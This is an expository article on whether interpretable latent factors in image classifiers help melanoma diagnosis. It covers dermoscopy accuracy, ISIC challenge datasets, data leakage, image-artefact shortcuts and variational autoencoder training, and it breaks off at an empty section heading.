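# Do Interpretable Latent Factors Help Diagnose Melanoma? Evidence from ISIC Dermoscopy Images

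## Melanoma, dermoscopy and the idea of latent factors

Melanoma is a cancer of melanocytes, the cells that give skin its colour. Dermatologists usually look for it by dermoscopy, examining or photographing a mole through a magnifying device that removes glare and shows structures below the skin's surface. Researchers have trained image classifiers on these photographs, many from the public archive of the International Skin Imaging Collaboration (ISIC), which also runs classification challenges. Most of these classifiers output a score without an explanation. Some researchers have instead built models with interpretable latent factors, internal variables that each stand for one way in which images differ, such as the darkness of the lesion or the amount of hair across it. They hope that reading these variables will help people diagnose melanoma better or spot a bad classifier sooner.

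### Melanomas, moles and early diagnosis

The National Cancer Institute's SEER *Statistics at a Glance* page gives estimates of 112,000 new melanomas and 8,510 deaths in the United States for 2026. Five-year relative survival, which leaves out deaths from other causes, is 100% when the cancer is found still confined to the place where it began, 76% once it has reached nearby lymph nodes, and 34% once it has spread to distant parts of the body.

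Those numbers are the usual argument for early diagnosis, but they somewhat overstate its benefit. Kittler (2021), in *Evolution of the Clinical, Dermoscopic and Pathologic Diagnosis of Melanoma*, argues that awareness campaigns, dermoscopy and pathologists' falling thresholds have together inflated the count of very early melanomas, and that nobody knows how dangerous these are to patients. The American Cancer Society (2026) expects American doctors to diagnose 122,680 melanomas in situ this year, which are melanomas that have not grown below the outermost layer of skin. They would outnumber invasive melanomas, and the 112,000 does not include them. Some of these lesions would presumably never have harmed anyone, so a tool that finds more melanomas does not necessarily save more people.

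Doctors most often confuse melanoma with the nevus, or benign mole, which also grows from melanocytes. A doctor who mistakes a melanoma for a nevus delays the surgery that could cure it. The opposite error puts the patient through an unnecessary operation and a good deal of worry.

### What dermoscopy shows

Through a dermatoscope, a clinician sees a mesh of brown lines (the pigment network), dots and globules, streaks at the edge, blood vessels, and white or blue-grey areas. The benefit of seeing these features is fairly well established. The Cochrane review *How accurate is dermoscopy compared to visual inspection of the skin* pooled studies published up to August 2016 and worked through an example of 1,000 suspicious lesions, 120 of them melanomas. If doctors wrongly suspected 176 harmless lesions, they would find 91 of the melanomas with the naked eye and 110 with a dermatoscope added.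 If they instead found 96 melanomas, dermoscopy would cut the false alarms from 220 to 44.

Those figures come from doctors who examined patients in person. Doctors working only from dermoscopic photographs found about 81% of melanomas, compared with 92% in person at the same rate of false alarms. The comparison is rough because the two sets of studies covered different lesions, but it is relevant here because an image classifier also works from photographs.

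Diagnostic accuracy also depends on the clinician's skill. *Dermoscopy at an Inflection Point* (Pham, Chan and colleagues, 2026) cites a meta-analysis of 100 studies in which experienced dermatologists using dermoscopy caught 85.7% of melanomas and correctly ruled out melanoma in 81.3% of other lesions. For inexperienced dermatologists, the figures were 78.0% and 69.5%. Primary care physicians correctly ruled out melanoma in 91.3% of other lesions but missed half of the melanomas.

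Doctors have tried to write that skill down, and the best-known attempt is the ABCDE list for naked-eye examination: asymmetry, border irregularity, colour variation, diameter above 6 mm, and evolution (change over time). Kittler points out that the original ABCD came from expert clinicians' judgement, not statistics, and that the size limit is awkward because every melanoma starts out smaller than 6 mm.

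Two different lists share the name "7-point checklist". The older Glasgow version is for the naked eye and scores things like a change in size, bleeding or itch. The dermoscopic version, which matters more for ISIC images, scores seven signs visible through the dermatoscope. *Dermoscopy of Melanoma and Non-melanoma Skin Cancers* divides them as follows:

- Major signs, two points each: an atypical pigment network, a blue-whitish veil (a hazy bluish patch), and an atypical vascular pattern (blood vessels of unusual shape).
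- Minor signs, one point each: irregular dots or globules, irregular streaks, irregular blotches, and regression structures (scar-like or grainy areas where part of the lesion has disappeared).

A lesion with a blue-whitish veil and irregular streaks therefore scores three. Machine-learning researchers call signs like these "concepts", and some build classifiers directly from them.

A Cochrane review found no evidence that naming dermoscopic signs makes doctors more accurate, but its estimate was too imprecise to rule out a real benefit or harm. Some melanomas also lack these signs. Pham and colleagues describe a series of melanomas that doctors had monitored with repeated photographs, in which 59.2% had developed none of the conventional melanoma-specific features. Doctors detected those only by comparing photographs taken at different times, so a variable that a model infers from one photograph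 cannot capture the change that revealed them.

### How biopsy settles the diagnosis

Doctors use dermoscopy mainly to decide who gets a biopsy. In a biopsy, a doctor removes all or part of the lesion, and a pathologist examines thin slices of it under a microscope. Researchers treat the pathologist's diagnosis as correct when they score doctors or classifiers. Lesions that look harmless usually aren't removed, so researchers rely on follow-up over time or on an expert's opinion, which Cochrane considers unlikely to be reliable.

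A pathologist's diagnosis is not definitive. In *Pathologists’ diagnosis of invasive melanoma and melanocytic proliferations*, Elmore, Barnhill and colleagues (2017) gave slides from 240 biopsies to 187 American pathologists and compared their answers with the consensus of three experienced specialists. The pathologists agreed with the consensus on 92% of readings of plainly benign lesions and 72% of readings of the thicker invasive melanomas. Agreement was 25% to 43% in the three classes between these, which range from moderately abnormal moles to thin invasive melanomas. Because most biopsies in ordinary practice are benign, Elmore and colleagues estimate that a panel of specialists like this one would confirm 82.8% of all diagnoses.

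Specialists disagree with each other too. In *Discordance, accuracy and reproducibility study of pathologists’ diagnosis of melanoma*, eight expert pathologists reviewed 792 suspicious lesions from German hospitals. All eight agreed on 53.5% of the lesions, and at least five agreed on 90.9%. All eight agreed on only 10 of the 73 non-invasive melanomas. A classifier counted as wrong on an early melanoma may therefore be contradicting a label that another pathologist would not have given.

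### From a score to a decision

An image classifier takes a photograph and returns a number, usually between 0 and 1, that rises with the evidence for melanoma. Developers often describe this number as a probability, but a score of 0.3 means a 30% chance only if about 30% of lesions with that score turn out to be melanomas. To get a decision, someone must choose a threshold and flag every lesion that scores above it. A lower threshold catches more melanomas but also raises more false alarms.

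Counting ABCDE signs involves the same trade-off. According to figures from Thomas and colleagues in *Melanoma Biomarkers and Their Potential Application for In Vivo Diagnostic Imaging Modalities*, requiring two signs detects 89.3% of melanomas and correctly rules out melanoma in 65.3% of benign lesions. Requiring three signs detects about 65.6% of melanomas and rules out melanoma in 80% of benign lesions.

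PROVE-AI, a study that tested an open-source classifier on 603 lesions from 435 people, gives a realistic case. Its investigators fixed the threshold in advance and aimed to catch 95% of melanomas. The percentages that Pham and colleagues report from it work out to these counts:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Melanoma | 92 | 3 | 95 |
| Not melanoma | 318 | 190 | 508 |

Sensitivity is the share of melanomas that the classifier flags, here 92 of 95 (96.8%). Specificity is the share of other lesions that it correctly leaves unflagged, here 190 of 508 (37.4%). Only 92 of the 410 flagged lesions (22.4%) were melanomas, so removing every flagged lesion would mean many unnecessary surgeries.

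Plain accuracy, the share of all lesions classified correctly, is a poor guide here. The classifier in this table scores 47%, while one that never flagged melanoma would score 84%, because 508 of the 603 lesions were not melanoma. Balanced accuracy removes that advantage by averaging the accuracy within each class. With two classes, it is the mean of sensitivity and specificity, which is 67.1% for the real classifier and 50% for the one that never flags melanoma. With more than two diagnoses, the average covers all of them.

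All of these measures depend on the threshold, but the AUC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve) does not. It is the chance that the classifier scores a randomly chosen melanoma above a randomly chosen benign lesion. If two melanomas score 0.9 and 0.4, and three nevi score 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1, there are six melanoma–nevus pairs. The melanoma scores higher in five of them (0.4 loses to 0.6), so the AUC is 5/6, or about 0.83. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1. A high AUC means that a good threshold may exist, but the one a clinic uses could still be a poor one.

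### Latent factors

A colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels, a common input size, contains 150,528 numbers, and no single one of them means much. Older programs dealt with this by measuring things that people had already named. Pedersen, Sydendal and colleagues (2025), in *Robustness and sex differences in skin cancer detection*, revived that approach on smartphone photographs of skin lesions. They "folded" the outline of each lesion to measure its asymmetry, counted pixels in the colour range of a blue-whitish veil, and ended with ten such measurements, x₁ to x₁₀. Their formula for the chance of cancer is

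P(cancer) = σ(θ₁x₁ + θ₂x₂ + … + θ₁₀x₁₀)

where each θ is a weight that the program learns from the data, and σ(t) = 1 / (1 + e⁻ᵗ) squeezes any number into the range from 0 to 1. Anyone can look up how much asymmetry counts. The AUC was 0.745 for women and 0.727 for men. A convolutional neural network, a type of classifier that learns its own features from the pixels, reached 0.716 and 0.758.

Latent factors are variables that a model finds for itself and that are meant to be readable by people. They are called latent because the model infers them from the image and nobody measures them directly. A variational autoencoder, for instance, compresses each image into a few dozen numbers or fewer and learns to rebuild the image from them, so it tends to keep the information that best explains how images differ.

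A simple model might have just two factors, d for the darkness of the lesion and h for the amount of hair. Raising d and rebuilding the image makes the lesion darker without changing the hair, while raising h adds hair without changing the lesion. Researchers call this a latent traversal, and they call a model disentangled when each factor tracks only one real source of variation. Here d is a diagnostic factor, meaning it carries evidence about melanoma, and h is a nuisance factor, meaning it should not affect the diagnosis.

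Suppose, using invented numbers, that a classifier computes its score from the two factors as σ(−3 + 2d + h). A lesion with d = 1 and no hair gets σ(−1), about 0.27. The same lesion with h = 2 gets σ(1), about 0.73. With a threshold of 0.5, hair alone changes the classification from benign to suspected melanoma. An auditor could see the cause in the weight on h, set that weight to zero, and test the classifier again.

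Hair might get such a weight because the melanomas in the training photographs happened to come from hairier patients. Hair would then help the classifier on those photographs and mislead it elsewhere. A feature that goes with the diagnosis in the training images but is not evidence of disease is called a shortcut. Pedersen and colleagues list hair as one possible shortcut in skin images, along with surgical markers, lighting, the type of dermatoscope and the tone of the surrounding skin. An auditor would want to see each of these as a separate variable. A clinician can use the factors to judge a particular score. If it is high because of an irregular pigment network, she can look at the network and decide whether she agrees, and she can ignore a score that is high because of something she knows to be irrelevant.

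Both uses depend on the factors meaning what people think they mean, which is the weak point of the idea. The model does not label its variables, so a person names each one by looking at the rebuilt images, and the name can be wrong. Even darkness is ambiguous, since a dim photograph makes a harmless mole look dark. If d also encodes some trace of hair, setting the weight on h to zero removes only part of the shortcut, even though the formula no longer appears to use hair.

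### Four meanings of "helps diagnosis"

The claim that interpretable factors help diagnosis can mean four different things, and evidence for one is not evidence for the others.

One claim is that separating the latent factors makes the classifier more accurate. To test this, researchers train one model with separated factors and another without them on the same images, then compare the two on images from other hospitals and cameras. The model without separated factors must be a strong classifier, because beating a weak one would be little evidence for the claim. The result of Pedersen and colleagues suggests that interpretable inputs need not reduce accuracy much, but they did not set out to compare their two models, and their measurements were hand-crafted rather than learned.

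Interpretable factors could help people find a model's faults before anyone uses it on patients, even if they don't make the model more accurate. The right way to test this is an audit. Researchers can train a classifier on data with a planted shortcut, then check whether people who can see the factors find the shortcut more often than people who have only the usual accuracy tables. They should also count how often people report shortcuts that aren't there, because an auditor who blames hair in every model will be right whenever hair is the shortcut.

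Showing that explanations help doctors decide better requires a reader study, in which clinicians diagnose a fixed set of images with and without assistance. Some doctors must see the score without the explanation, because the score alone may account for any improvement over unaided doctors. Such tests are rare. Pham and colleagues cite a systematic review of 37 studies that applied explainable AI to skin cancer images, and only three of them measured any effect on people's performance or confidence.

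The final claim is that patients fare better, with fewer missed or late melanomas and fewer needless operations. Only studies of real care can support this claim, and randomised trials support it best because chance decides which patients get the tool. Pham and colleagues describe a trial that shows a promising tool may not bring these benefits. In it, 315 adults at high risk of melanoma received either usual care or usual care plus three-dimensional photography of the whole body, repeated dermoscopic images and specialist review every six months. The extra imaging led to more excisions and biopsies and cost more, but doctors found about the same number of cancers in each group over two years.

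## What the ISIC challenge datasets measure and miss

The ISIC challenges provide images with reliable diagnoses and strong classifiers to compare against, both of which are needed to test whether interpretable factors make a classifier more accurate. Since 2016, ISIC has released skin images with their diagnoses, withheld the diagnoses for a separate test set, and ranked teams by how well their algorithms did on that set. The rankings are useful, but the images differ from those seen in a clinic, and a classifier can do well on them for reasons that have little to do with disease.

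### The datasets, 2016 to 2025

The size of the final 2024 test set comes from *Automated triage of cancer-suspicious skin lesions with 3D total-body photography* (Kurtansky, Gillis and colleagues, 2025). The MILK10k sizes come from ISIC's *MILK10k Benchmark* and the description ISIC publishes with the training images. The other sizes come from ISIC's *Public International Image Database*.

| Challenge | Training images | Test images | What teams had to tell apart |
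|---|---|---|---|
| 2016 | 900 | 379 | Melanoma and benign lesions |
| 2017 | 2,000 | 600 | Three diagnoses |
| 2018 | 10,015 | 1,512 | Seven diagnoses |
| 2019 | 25,331 | 8,238 | Eight diagnoses, plus lesions that were none of these |
| 2020 | 33,126 | 10,982 | Melanoma and benign lesions, with many images per patient |
| 2024 | 401,059 | 370,704 | Skin cancer and everything else, in crops from whole-body photographs |
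| MILK10k (2025) | 10,480 (5,240 lesions) | 958 (479 lesions) | Eleven diagnoses |

The first challenge was small, with 75 melanomas among its 379 test images, according to *Comparison of computer systems and ranking criteria for automatic melanoma detection*. The diagnoses came from biopsy or from experts who reviewed the image. ISIC also invited teams to outline each lesion and to find clinical signs in it. Finding signs is close to what an interpretable model has to do, but few teams tried it. *Skin Lesion Analysis toward Melanoma Detection* (2016) reports four submissions for finding signs and 25 for diagnosis in 2016. *Skin Lesion Analysis Toward Melanoma Detection 2018* (Codella, Rotemberg and colleagues, 2019) reports 25 and 159 for the same tasks in 2018.

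For 2018, ISIC used HAM10000, a collection from the Medical University of Vienna. In 2019 it added BCN20000, a set from the Hospital Clínic in Barcelona that the organisers designed to be closer to everyday practice. *Skin lesion classification using ensembles of multi-resolution EfficientNets with meta data* lists a third source, MSK. The combined training images include 4,522 melanomas, according to *AI Techniques of Dermoscopy Image Analysis*.

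The 2020 set has only 584 melanomas among its 33,126 images, but it links each image to one of 2,056 patients (Akash, Kaushik and Sivaswamy, 2023, *Evidence-Driven Differential Diagnosis of Malignant Melanoma*). ISIC wanted to know whether algorithms would do better if they could compare a lesion with the patient's other moles, as dermatologists do when they look for an "ugly duckling" that doesn't match the rest.

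The 2024 challenge replaced dermoscopy images with 15 mm squares cropped from three-dimensional photographs of the whole body. The squares show about as much detail as a smartphone close-up, and they came from nine clinics in Australia, Europe and New York. Melanomas are extremely rare, with 157 in the training images and 99 in the final test set. Doctors never biopsied the lesions in 99.7% of the training images, so the label "benign" mostly means that nobody saw a reason to remove the lesion.

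MILK10k, which ISIC opened as an ongoing benchmark in August 2025, pairs a close-up photograph of each lesion with a dermoscopic one. The training and test lesions come from the same sources in Vienna, Ankara, Queensland, New York and Skopje. According to ISIC, doctors had biopsied or removed 95.7% of the 5,240 training lesions.

*Validation of artificial intelligence prediction models for skin cancer diagnosis* (Combalia, Codella and colleagues, 2022) describes how diagnoses were confirmed for the 2019 challenge. A pathologist's report confirmed every malignant lesion. For benign lesions that had not been removed, the organisers accepted unanimous agreement among at least three experts, monitoring over time, or confocal microscopy, which images living skin at high magnification. They excluded borderline melanocytic lesions, which fall between a mole and a melanoma. These are presumably among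 the lesions on which the pathologists in Elmore and colleagues' study agreed least, so the test set has a smaller share of ambiguous lesions than doctors see in practice.

### Where the scores stand

ISIC has changed both the images and the measure from year to year, so the winning scores don't form a line of progress.

- In 2017 the organisers scored classifiers by AUC. The team that came first on melanoma reported 0.874 in *Data, Depth, and Design* (2017).
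- In 2019 the measure was balanced accuracy over nine categories. The winner, a team from Hamburg, scored 63.6%, according to ISIC.
- The 2020 test set is still open for entries, again by AUC. As of September 2026 the best of the 200 entries on ISIC's live leaderboard stood at 0.949.
- The 2024 measure was the part of the AUC that lies above 80% sensitivity, because a clinic would not accept a tool that misses more cancers than that. A perfect score is 0.2 and guessing gives 0.02. The winner scored 0.1726, and its ordinary AUC was 0.967.
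- MILK10k uses the macro F1 score. F1 for one diagnosis is 2PR / (P + R), where P is the share of the lesions given that diagnosis that really have it, and R is the share of lesions with the diagnosis that the algorithm finds. ISIC averages this over the eleven diagnoses.

The leading models' scores on the older sets are now close together. The hundredth entry on the 2020 leaderboard has an AUC of 0.923, only 0.026 behind the first. In 2024 less than 0.001 separated the five prize winners. By a standard approximation, an AUC of 0.967 measured on 342 cancers has a standard error of about 0.007. Testing every algorithm on the same images makes comparisons between them less uncertain, but a gap of 0.001 is still no reason to prefer one model to another. Codella and colleagues found that algorithms with equal test scores can differ in how well they generalise. An interpretable model that ranks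 thirtieth may therefore be as good as the winner in practice.

A high AUC also doesn't settle which threshold to use. Akash and colleagues compare their model with an earlier one, CI-Net, which has an AUC of 0.923 on the 2020 images but catches only 32.2% of melanomas while correctly clearing 91.8% of benign lesions. A single classifier could have all three figures only if its sensitivity jumped to around 98% with a slightly lower threshold, so they may come from different tests. The general point holds without these figures, because the top-ranked algorithm of the 2020 challenge cleared only 37.4% of harmless lesions in PROVE-AI, as *Prospective validation of dermoscopy-based open-source artificial intelligence* reports.

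The camera system used in the 2024 challenge measures each lesion's size, colour contrast, border irregularity and similar properties. Kurtansky and colleagues retrained the winning model on different subsets of its inputs. It reached an AUC of 0.939 with those measurements alone, compared with 0.922 with the image crops alone. The interpretable measurements therefore outperformed the images, at least for low-resolution photographs and with measurements already made by someone else's software. The same experiment also shows how a contest can reward the wrong thing. Adding basic details about the patient and the lesion, including the name of the hospital, raised another version's AUC from 0.949 to 0.957.

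### Splitting the data without leakage

Researchers who build a new model usually can't rely on ISIC's hidden test set alone, so they divide the public images into training and test sets themselves. This can cause leakage, where the model scores well by recognising test images that are nearly identical to training images. Leakage is easy to cause by accident with ISIC's data because some lesions appear in several photographs and some patients have dozens of lesions.

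Suppose a researcher assigns images at random, 80% to training and 20% to testing. For a lesion with k photographs, the chance that a given test photograph has at least one sibling in the training set is

1 − 0.2ᵏ⁻¹

If a random split puts 80% of images in the training set, a test image of a lesion photographed twice has an 80% chance that the other photograph is in training. For a lesion photographed three times, the chance that at least one of the other two is in training is 96%. The 2020 set has about 16 images per patient, so after a random split almost every test image shows a patient whose other moles are in the training set. Images of different moles on one person share the skin tone, often the hair and lighting, and sometimes the diagnosis.

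Exact copies are a separate problem. The 2020 release lists 425 duplicate pairs, and dropping one image from each leaves about 32,700 training images. Pedersen and colleagues cite a much stricter clean-up that removed identical images and "duplicates having the same patient IDs", cutting the training set from 33,126 images to 3,078 and the test set from 10,982 to 690. Most of the discarded images were presumably further photographs of patients already in the set, since nothing else suggests that nine in ten are copies. Because the two clean-ups appear to remove different kinds of images, a paper that reports "duplicates removed" should state its rule.

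The archive also contains copies under different ISIC numbers. Cino, Mazzeo and colleagues (2026), in *When AI and Experts Agree on Error*, searched the 2019 images for heavy hair and found the same lesion under three numbers. The 2019 set also includes the 2018 training images, so a model trained on the 2019 set and tested on those images is being tested on images it was trained on. MILK10k makes this overlap easier to avoid because its metadata give the old ISIC number of any dermoscopic image that was already in the archive.

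A sound split takes the following steps:

1. Look for copies by comparing the images themselves, across every dataset in use, as well as by checking the published lists.
2. Group the images. Any two that share a patient, share a lesion or are copies of each other go into the same group.
3. Assign whole groups to training, tuning or testing, with a similar share of melanomas in each. Akash and colleagues did this by patient in the 2020 set.
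4. Make any flipped, blurred or sharpened copies after the split, so that an image and its altered versions stay on the same side.
5. Use the tuning images to choose the threshold and the number of latent factors, and open the test images once.
6. Keep at least one clinic out of training altogether.

The second step depends on what the dataset records. The 2019 metadata identify lesions but not patients, so Combalia and colleagues split the data by lesion, and two moles from one person could end up on opposite sides of the split. Identifiers can also be wrong. In PAD-UFES-20, a set of smartphone images from Brazil, Pedersen and colleagues found 45 lesion numbers that each belonged to more than one patient.

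Each score a team receives on a hidden test set reveals a little about that set. In 2024, teams could check their entries against a public part of the test data, and successful teams did so dozens to several hundred times. When ISIC scored the final entries on images that no team had received feedback on, 95.5% did worse than on the public part. Three of the five winners had been more than 700 places lower on the public leaderboard. Kurtansky and colleagues attribute the drop to a degree of overfitting. Some of it may only mean that the public images were easier, but the changes in rank among the winners suggest that the public ranking was a poor guide to the final one.

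### New clinics and unfamiliar diseases

The 2019 challenge is the best studied of the series because its organisers deliberately made it difficult. Combalia and colleagues tested 129 algorithms from 64 teams on images from Vienna and Barcelona, with some from Turkey, New Zealand, Sweden and Argentina. They also included diseases absent from the training images and asked teams to label them as unknown.

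The best algorithm reached a balanced accuracy of 82.0% on the Vienna images and 58.8% on the Barcelona images. The median algorithm fell from 68% to 42%. Both clinics had supplied training images, so the drop does not come from moving to a new hospital. Unfamiliar diseases explain part of it, since the median on Barcelona rises to 49% without them. The remaining 19-point gap probably reflects harder and less tidy pictures.

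In other tests, though, classifiers did worse on images from sources absent from their training data. The ASCO Post's *Performance of Machine-Learning Classifiers in the Diagnosis of Pigmented Skin Lesions* describes a 2018 contest between 511 physicians and 139 algorithms. The algorithms outperformed the physicians, but the top three algorithms' lead over human experts shrank on images from clinics that had supplied no training data. In *Testing concept-level audits of melanoma classifiers with diffusion counterfactuals*, Rahman, Islam and colleagues (2026) trained a classifier on Derm7pt, a dataset in which experts labelled the signs of the seven-point checklist. Its AUC was 0.833 on Derm7pt and 0.673 on the 2020 ISIC images.

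The algorithms were far worse on unfamiliar diseases than on unfamiliar images. The median algorithm recognised an unknown disease as unknown 1% of the time. The 25 best algorithms classified 47.1% of the images of unknown diseases as malignant, which in a clinic would lead to many unnecessary biopsies. The 18 dermatologists in the study also did poorly on these images, but they got 26% right, compared with 6% for the algorithms. The algorithms did better than the dermatologists in most other categories.

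Balanced accuracy understated the algorithms' failure to recognise unknown diseases. According to *Adaptive class rebalancing and spatial-aware metadata fusion for long-tailed skin lesion classification*, 2,047 of the 8,238 test images, about a quarter, showed such diseases. Because these images formed only one of nine equally weighted classes, an algorithm that recognised none of them lost at most 11 points. A latent-factor model faces the same difficulty, because it can only describe a new disease using the factors it learned from the old ones, and that description might look sensible.

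### Clues outside the lesion

In 2019 Alceu Bissoto and colleagues trained and tested classifiers on skin images with the lesion hidden. First they blacked out the lesion itself, then the rectangle around it, and finally about 70% of the picture, which also hid the lesion's size. The classifiers lost accuracy but still did far better than guessing.

Some of what remained could be legitimate evidence, since sun-damaged skin is more common in older people, who get more melanomas. But nobody can diagnose a particular mole from the skin beside it, so a classifier that does well in this test must be using information about the patient, the camera or the clinic. The experiment is easy to run, and anyone who proposes a set of factors could repeat it by checking whether the ones they call diagnostic still predict melanoma when the lesion is removed from the images.

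Bissoto (2024), in *Guiding Models to Mitigate Bias in Skin Lesion Analysis*, explains how the clues get in. Each hospital has its own way of taking pictures, and each contributes its own mix of diagnoses to the dataset. Anything typical of one hospital's pictures then goes with the diagnoses that hospital happened to send. The usual artefacts are these:

- **Hair** lies across the lesion and hides its border and texture.
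- **Rulers** appear because a doctor wanted to record the lesion's size, which is more likely when the lesion looked worrying.
- **Ink** marks the spot for a biopsy or a follow-up photograph. In the 2019 training images it was commoner around two other conditions, actinic keratosis and basal cell carcinoma. Algorithms found 53% of the melanomas that had pen marks, compared with 70% of melanomas overall.
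- **Dark corners** come from the round field of view of some dermatoscopes, so they reveal the device and perhaps the clinic.

Ink can also cause false positives. Rahman and colleagues cite an experiment in which skin markings cut a certified classifier's specificity from 84.1% to 45.8%. A shortcut can also raise a classifier's score. Algorithms found 80% of melanomas on palms and soles, where a larger share of the training lesions were melanomas, and Bissoto regards that figure as inflated. Pen-marked melanomas may be harder to classify for other reasons, so these comparisons suggest a shortcut but don't prove one. In Bissoto's tests, models that became robust to artefacts did not become more robust in general.

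Researchers can use labelled artefacts to check what a latent factor represents, for example by comparing a claimed "hair" factor with images that people have marked as hairy. Combalia and colleagues had medical students mark hair, pen, crust and ulceration in the 2019 images. MILK10k includes scores for hair, gel and skin markings on every image, but these come from another model, MONET, so agreement with them is weaker evidence than agreement with human labels.

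The ISIC datasets contain too few images of dark skin to test how well a model works on it. The 2019 organisers did not label images by skin tone, so nobody can work out how accurate those 129 algorithms were on dark skin. Pedersen and colleagues report that ISIC's metadata lack skin type and that reviews have found few or no images of darker skin. They also cite a survey in which only seven of 70 studies of deep learning for skin disease gave any information about skin tone. MILK10k does record skin tone, on a six-step scale from very dark to very light, but most of its patients are in the middle of the scale. Researchers have had to build separate collections, such as the Diverse Dermatology Images (DDI) set, to test models on dark skin. A latent-factor model trained on very few images of dark skin may treat skin tone as irrelevant variation or fail to separate it from the darkness of the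 lesion, and a test on ISIC images would not reveal either mistake.

### How rarity changes the meaning of a flag

Melanomas made up about 20% of the 2016 test images, 18% of the 2019 training images and 1.8% of the 2020 set. The 2024 test set had one melanoma for every 3,744 lesions. None of these is the rate in any particular clinic, and the clinic's rate affects how often a lesion flagged as melanoma is melanoma.

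Let p be the share of lesions that are melanomas. The share of flagged lesions that really are melanomas, called the positive predictive value, is

sensitivity × p / [sensitivity × p + (1 − specificity) × (1 − p)]

Take a classifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 80%, and give it 10,000 lesions.

| Share of melanomas | Melanomas flagged | Harmless lesions flagged | Flags that are right |
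|---|---|---|---|
| 26% | 2,340 | 1,480 | 61% |
| 1.76% (2020 set, 584 of 33,126) | 159 | 1,965 | 7.5% |
| 0.027% (2024 test set) | 2.4 | 1,999 | 0.12% |

The classifier is the same in every row, but a doctor who saw it tested on images that were 26% melanomas would trust it more than a doctor who had to check 13 flagged lesions for each melanoma. Screening every mole on the body requires a much higher specificity. At 90% sensitivity, the best 2024 entry still flagged 262 lesions per melanoma, a specificity of about 94%.

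The table also makes the classifier look slightly better than it is, because it holds sensitivity and specificity fixed when both vary with the kind of lesion. Moles that a doctor has selected for dermoscopy look more like melanoma than the ones she ignored, so a specificity measured on one group won't apply to the other.

When 12 or 13 of every 14 flags are false alarms, a clinician mostly needs an interpretable model's explanations to give her reasons to overrule it. A reader study in which 26% of cases are melanomas would instead mostly test whether the explanations help her confirm a flag.

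### Lesions that experts and models both get wrong

Some images may not contain enough information for a diagnosis. Cino and colleagues trained five neural networks on the ISIC 2019 images, retraining each with different images held out until it had been tested on every image. All five misclassified the same 823 images. If each network had made as many errors as it did, but on random images, the expected number of shared errors would be between zero and three.

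That comparison rules out little besides chance, because the networks learned from the same images and could share the same blind spots. Six dermatologists, each with more than 20 years of experience, therefore reviewed 190 difficult images and 80 that every network had classified correctly. They matched the recorded diagnosis on 29.6% of the difficult images and 66.2% of the others. Cohen's kappa, which measures agreement beyond chance (0 is none, 1 is perfect), was 0.08 for the difficult images and 0.61 for the others. The dermatologists identified 53% of the difficult melanomas, and they agreed less with one another on the difficult images.

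The contrast is somewhat exaggerated, because the comparison images were easy for all five networks and only ten of them were melanomas. Still, experts with no connection to the networks also struggled with the difficult images, which is decent evidence that the difficulty comes partly from the images themselves. The dermatologists flagged 18 of the 270 images as blurred or otherwise too poor to judge, and the share was higher among the difficult images. Automatic filtering would help, but a blur threshold that caught 83% of the poor images also threw out 37% of the good ones.

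In other cases, the recorded diagnosis may be wrong. Cino and colleagues think this is unlikely, because 245 of the 254 difficult images they could trace to HAM10000 had a pathologist's diagnosis. That is reassuring about clerical mistakes, but less so about early melanomas, on which pathologists often disagree.

Latent factors can't recover information that the photograph doesn't contain. But an interpretable model could show that its evidence is weak, for instance by placing a lesion midway between nevus and melanoma on every diagnostic factor. The challenge rankings don't reward this. ISIC could change that by letting algorithms abstain and scoring how well they choose when to do so.

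### What a challenge score can and cannot establish

A score on a hidden ISIC test set can establish that:

- one algorithm separates these diagnoses better than another on the same images, provided the gap is larger than the noise;
- a readable model gives up little accuracy compared with the strongest opaque ones, if both faced the same test;
- algorithms have improved on a weakness that the organisers built into the test, such as unfamiliar diseases in 2019.

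It cannot establish that:

- the algorithm looked at the lesion, which takes a test with the lesion hidden or the artefacts changed;
- a factor that someone has named "pigment network" tracks the pigment network, because ISIC scores only the diagnosis;
- the algorithm works on dark skin, on borderline lesions or at a clinic that sent no images;
- a given share of its flags will be right, which depends on the threshold and on how common melanoma is where doctors use it;
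- doctors decide better with it, or patients do better.

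## Training a model that separates diagnostic from nuisance factors

A classifier trained on ISIC images will use hair, ink or the camera if they help it match the labels. Some researchers therefore train models to separate diagnostic evidence from irrelevant variation. One approach lets a model find its own latent factors and reserves some of them for the diagnosis, which gives a person something to inspect. Another, adversarial unlearning, trains the classifier to remove information about an already labelled nuisance from its internal features. Both approaches aim to keep the diagnosis from depending on nuisance factors, but unlearning doesn't give a person anything new to inspect.

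### Inside a variational autoencoder

Most models that find their own factors are variational autoencoders (VAEs). Training repeats four steps for each image:

1. A neural network called the encoder reads the image and returns two numbers for each latent factor, a mean μ and a spread σ. Listone and Murano (2025), in *Latent Space Analysis for Interpretable Uncertainty in Melanoma Classification*, used an encoder that turns a colour photograph of 128 by 128 pixels, or 49,152 numbers, into 256 means and 256 spreads.
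2. For each factor, the program draws a random number ε from a standard bell curve (mean 0, spread 1) and sets the factor's value to z = μ + σε.
3. A second network, the decoder, rebuilds the image from the values of z.
4. The program scores the result and adjusts both networks slightly to improve the score.

Because of the noise in step 2, the decoder rarely gets exactly the same z twice, so it must produce similar images from similar codes. Without that smoothness, a latent traversal would be hard to interpret. Writing the draw as μ + σε lets the program calculate how a small change in μ or σ would alter the rebuilt image, which it must know to adjust the encoder.

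Training maximises the following quantity, L, for each image x:

L = E[log p(x | z)] − KL(q(z | x) ‖ p(z))

The first term is the reconstruction term. It measures how probable the decoder makes the original image, averaged over the random draws, and for photographs it usually comes down to the squared difference between original and rebuilt pixels. The second term is a Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, a measure of how far one probability distribution is from another. Here it compares the encoder's bell curve for this image, q(z | x), with a fixed standard bell curve, p(z), called the prior. For a single factor it equals

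½ (μ² + σ² − 1 − ln σ²)

If the encoder returns μ = 0 and σ = 1 for every image, the factor's KL term is 0, but the factor is noise that carries no information about the image. A factor with μ = 2 and σ = 0.1 for some image has a KL term of about 3.8. Using that factor lowers the total loss only if it improves the reconstruction term by more than 3.8, so the KL term acts as a penalty on information.

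The reconstruction term gives little weight to small features, even when they matter for diagnosing melanoma. Suppose a dark streak covers 0.5% of the image and differs from its surroundings by 0.3 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Leaving it out adds 0.005 × 0.3² = 0.00045 to the mean squared error. Getting the brightness of the whole image wrong by 0.05 adds 0.05² = 0.0025, more than five times as much. Training therefore pushes the model harder to encode the lighting than the streak, although the streak matters far more to a dermatologist.

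### Pushing the factors towards independence

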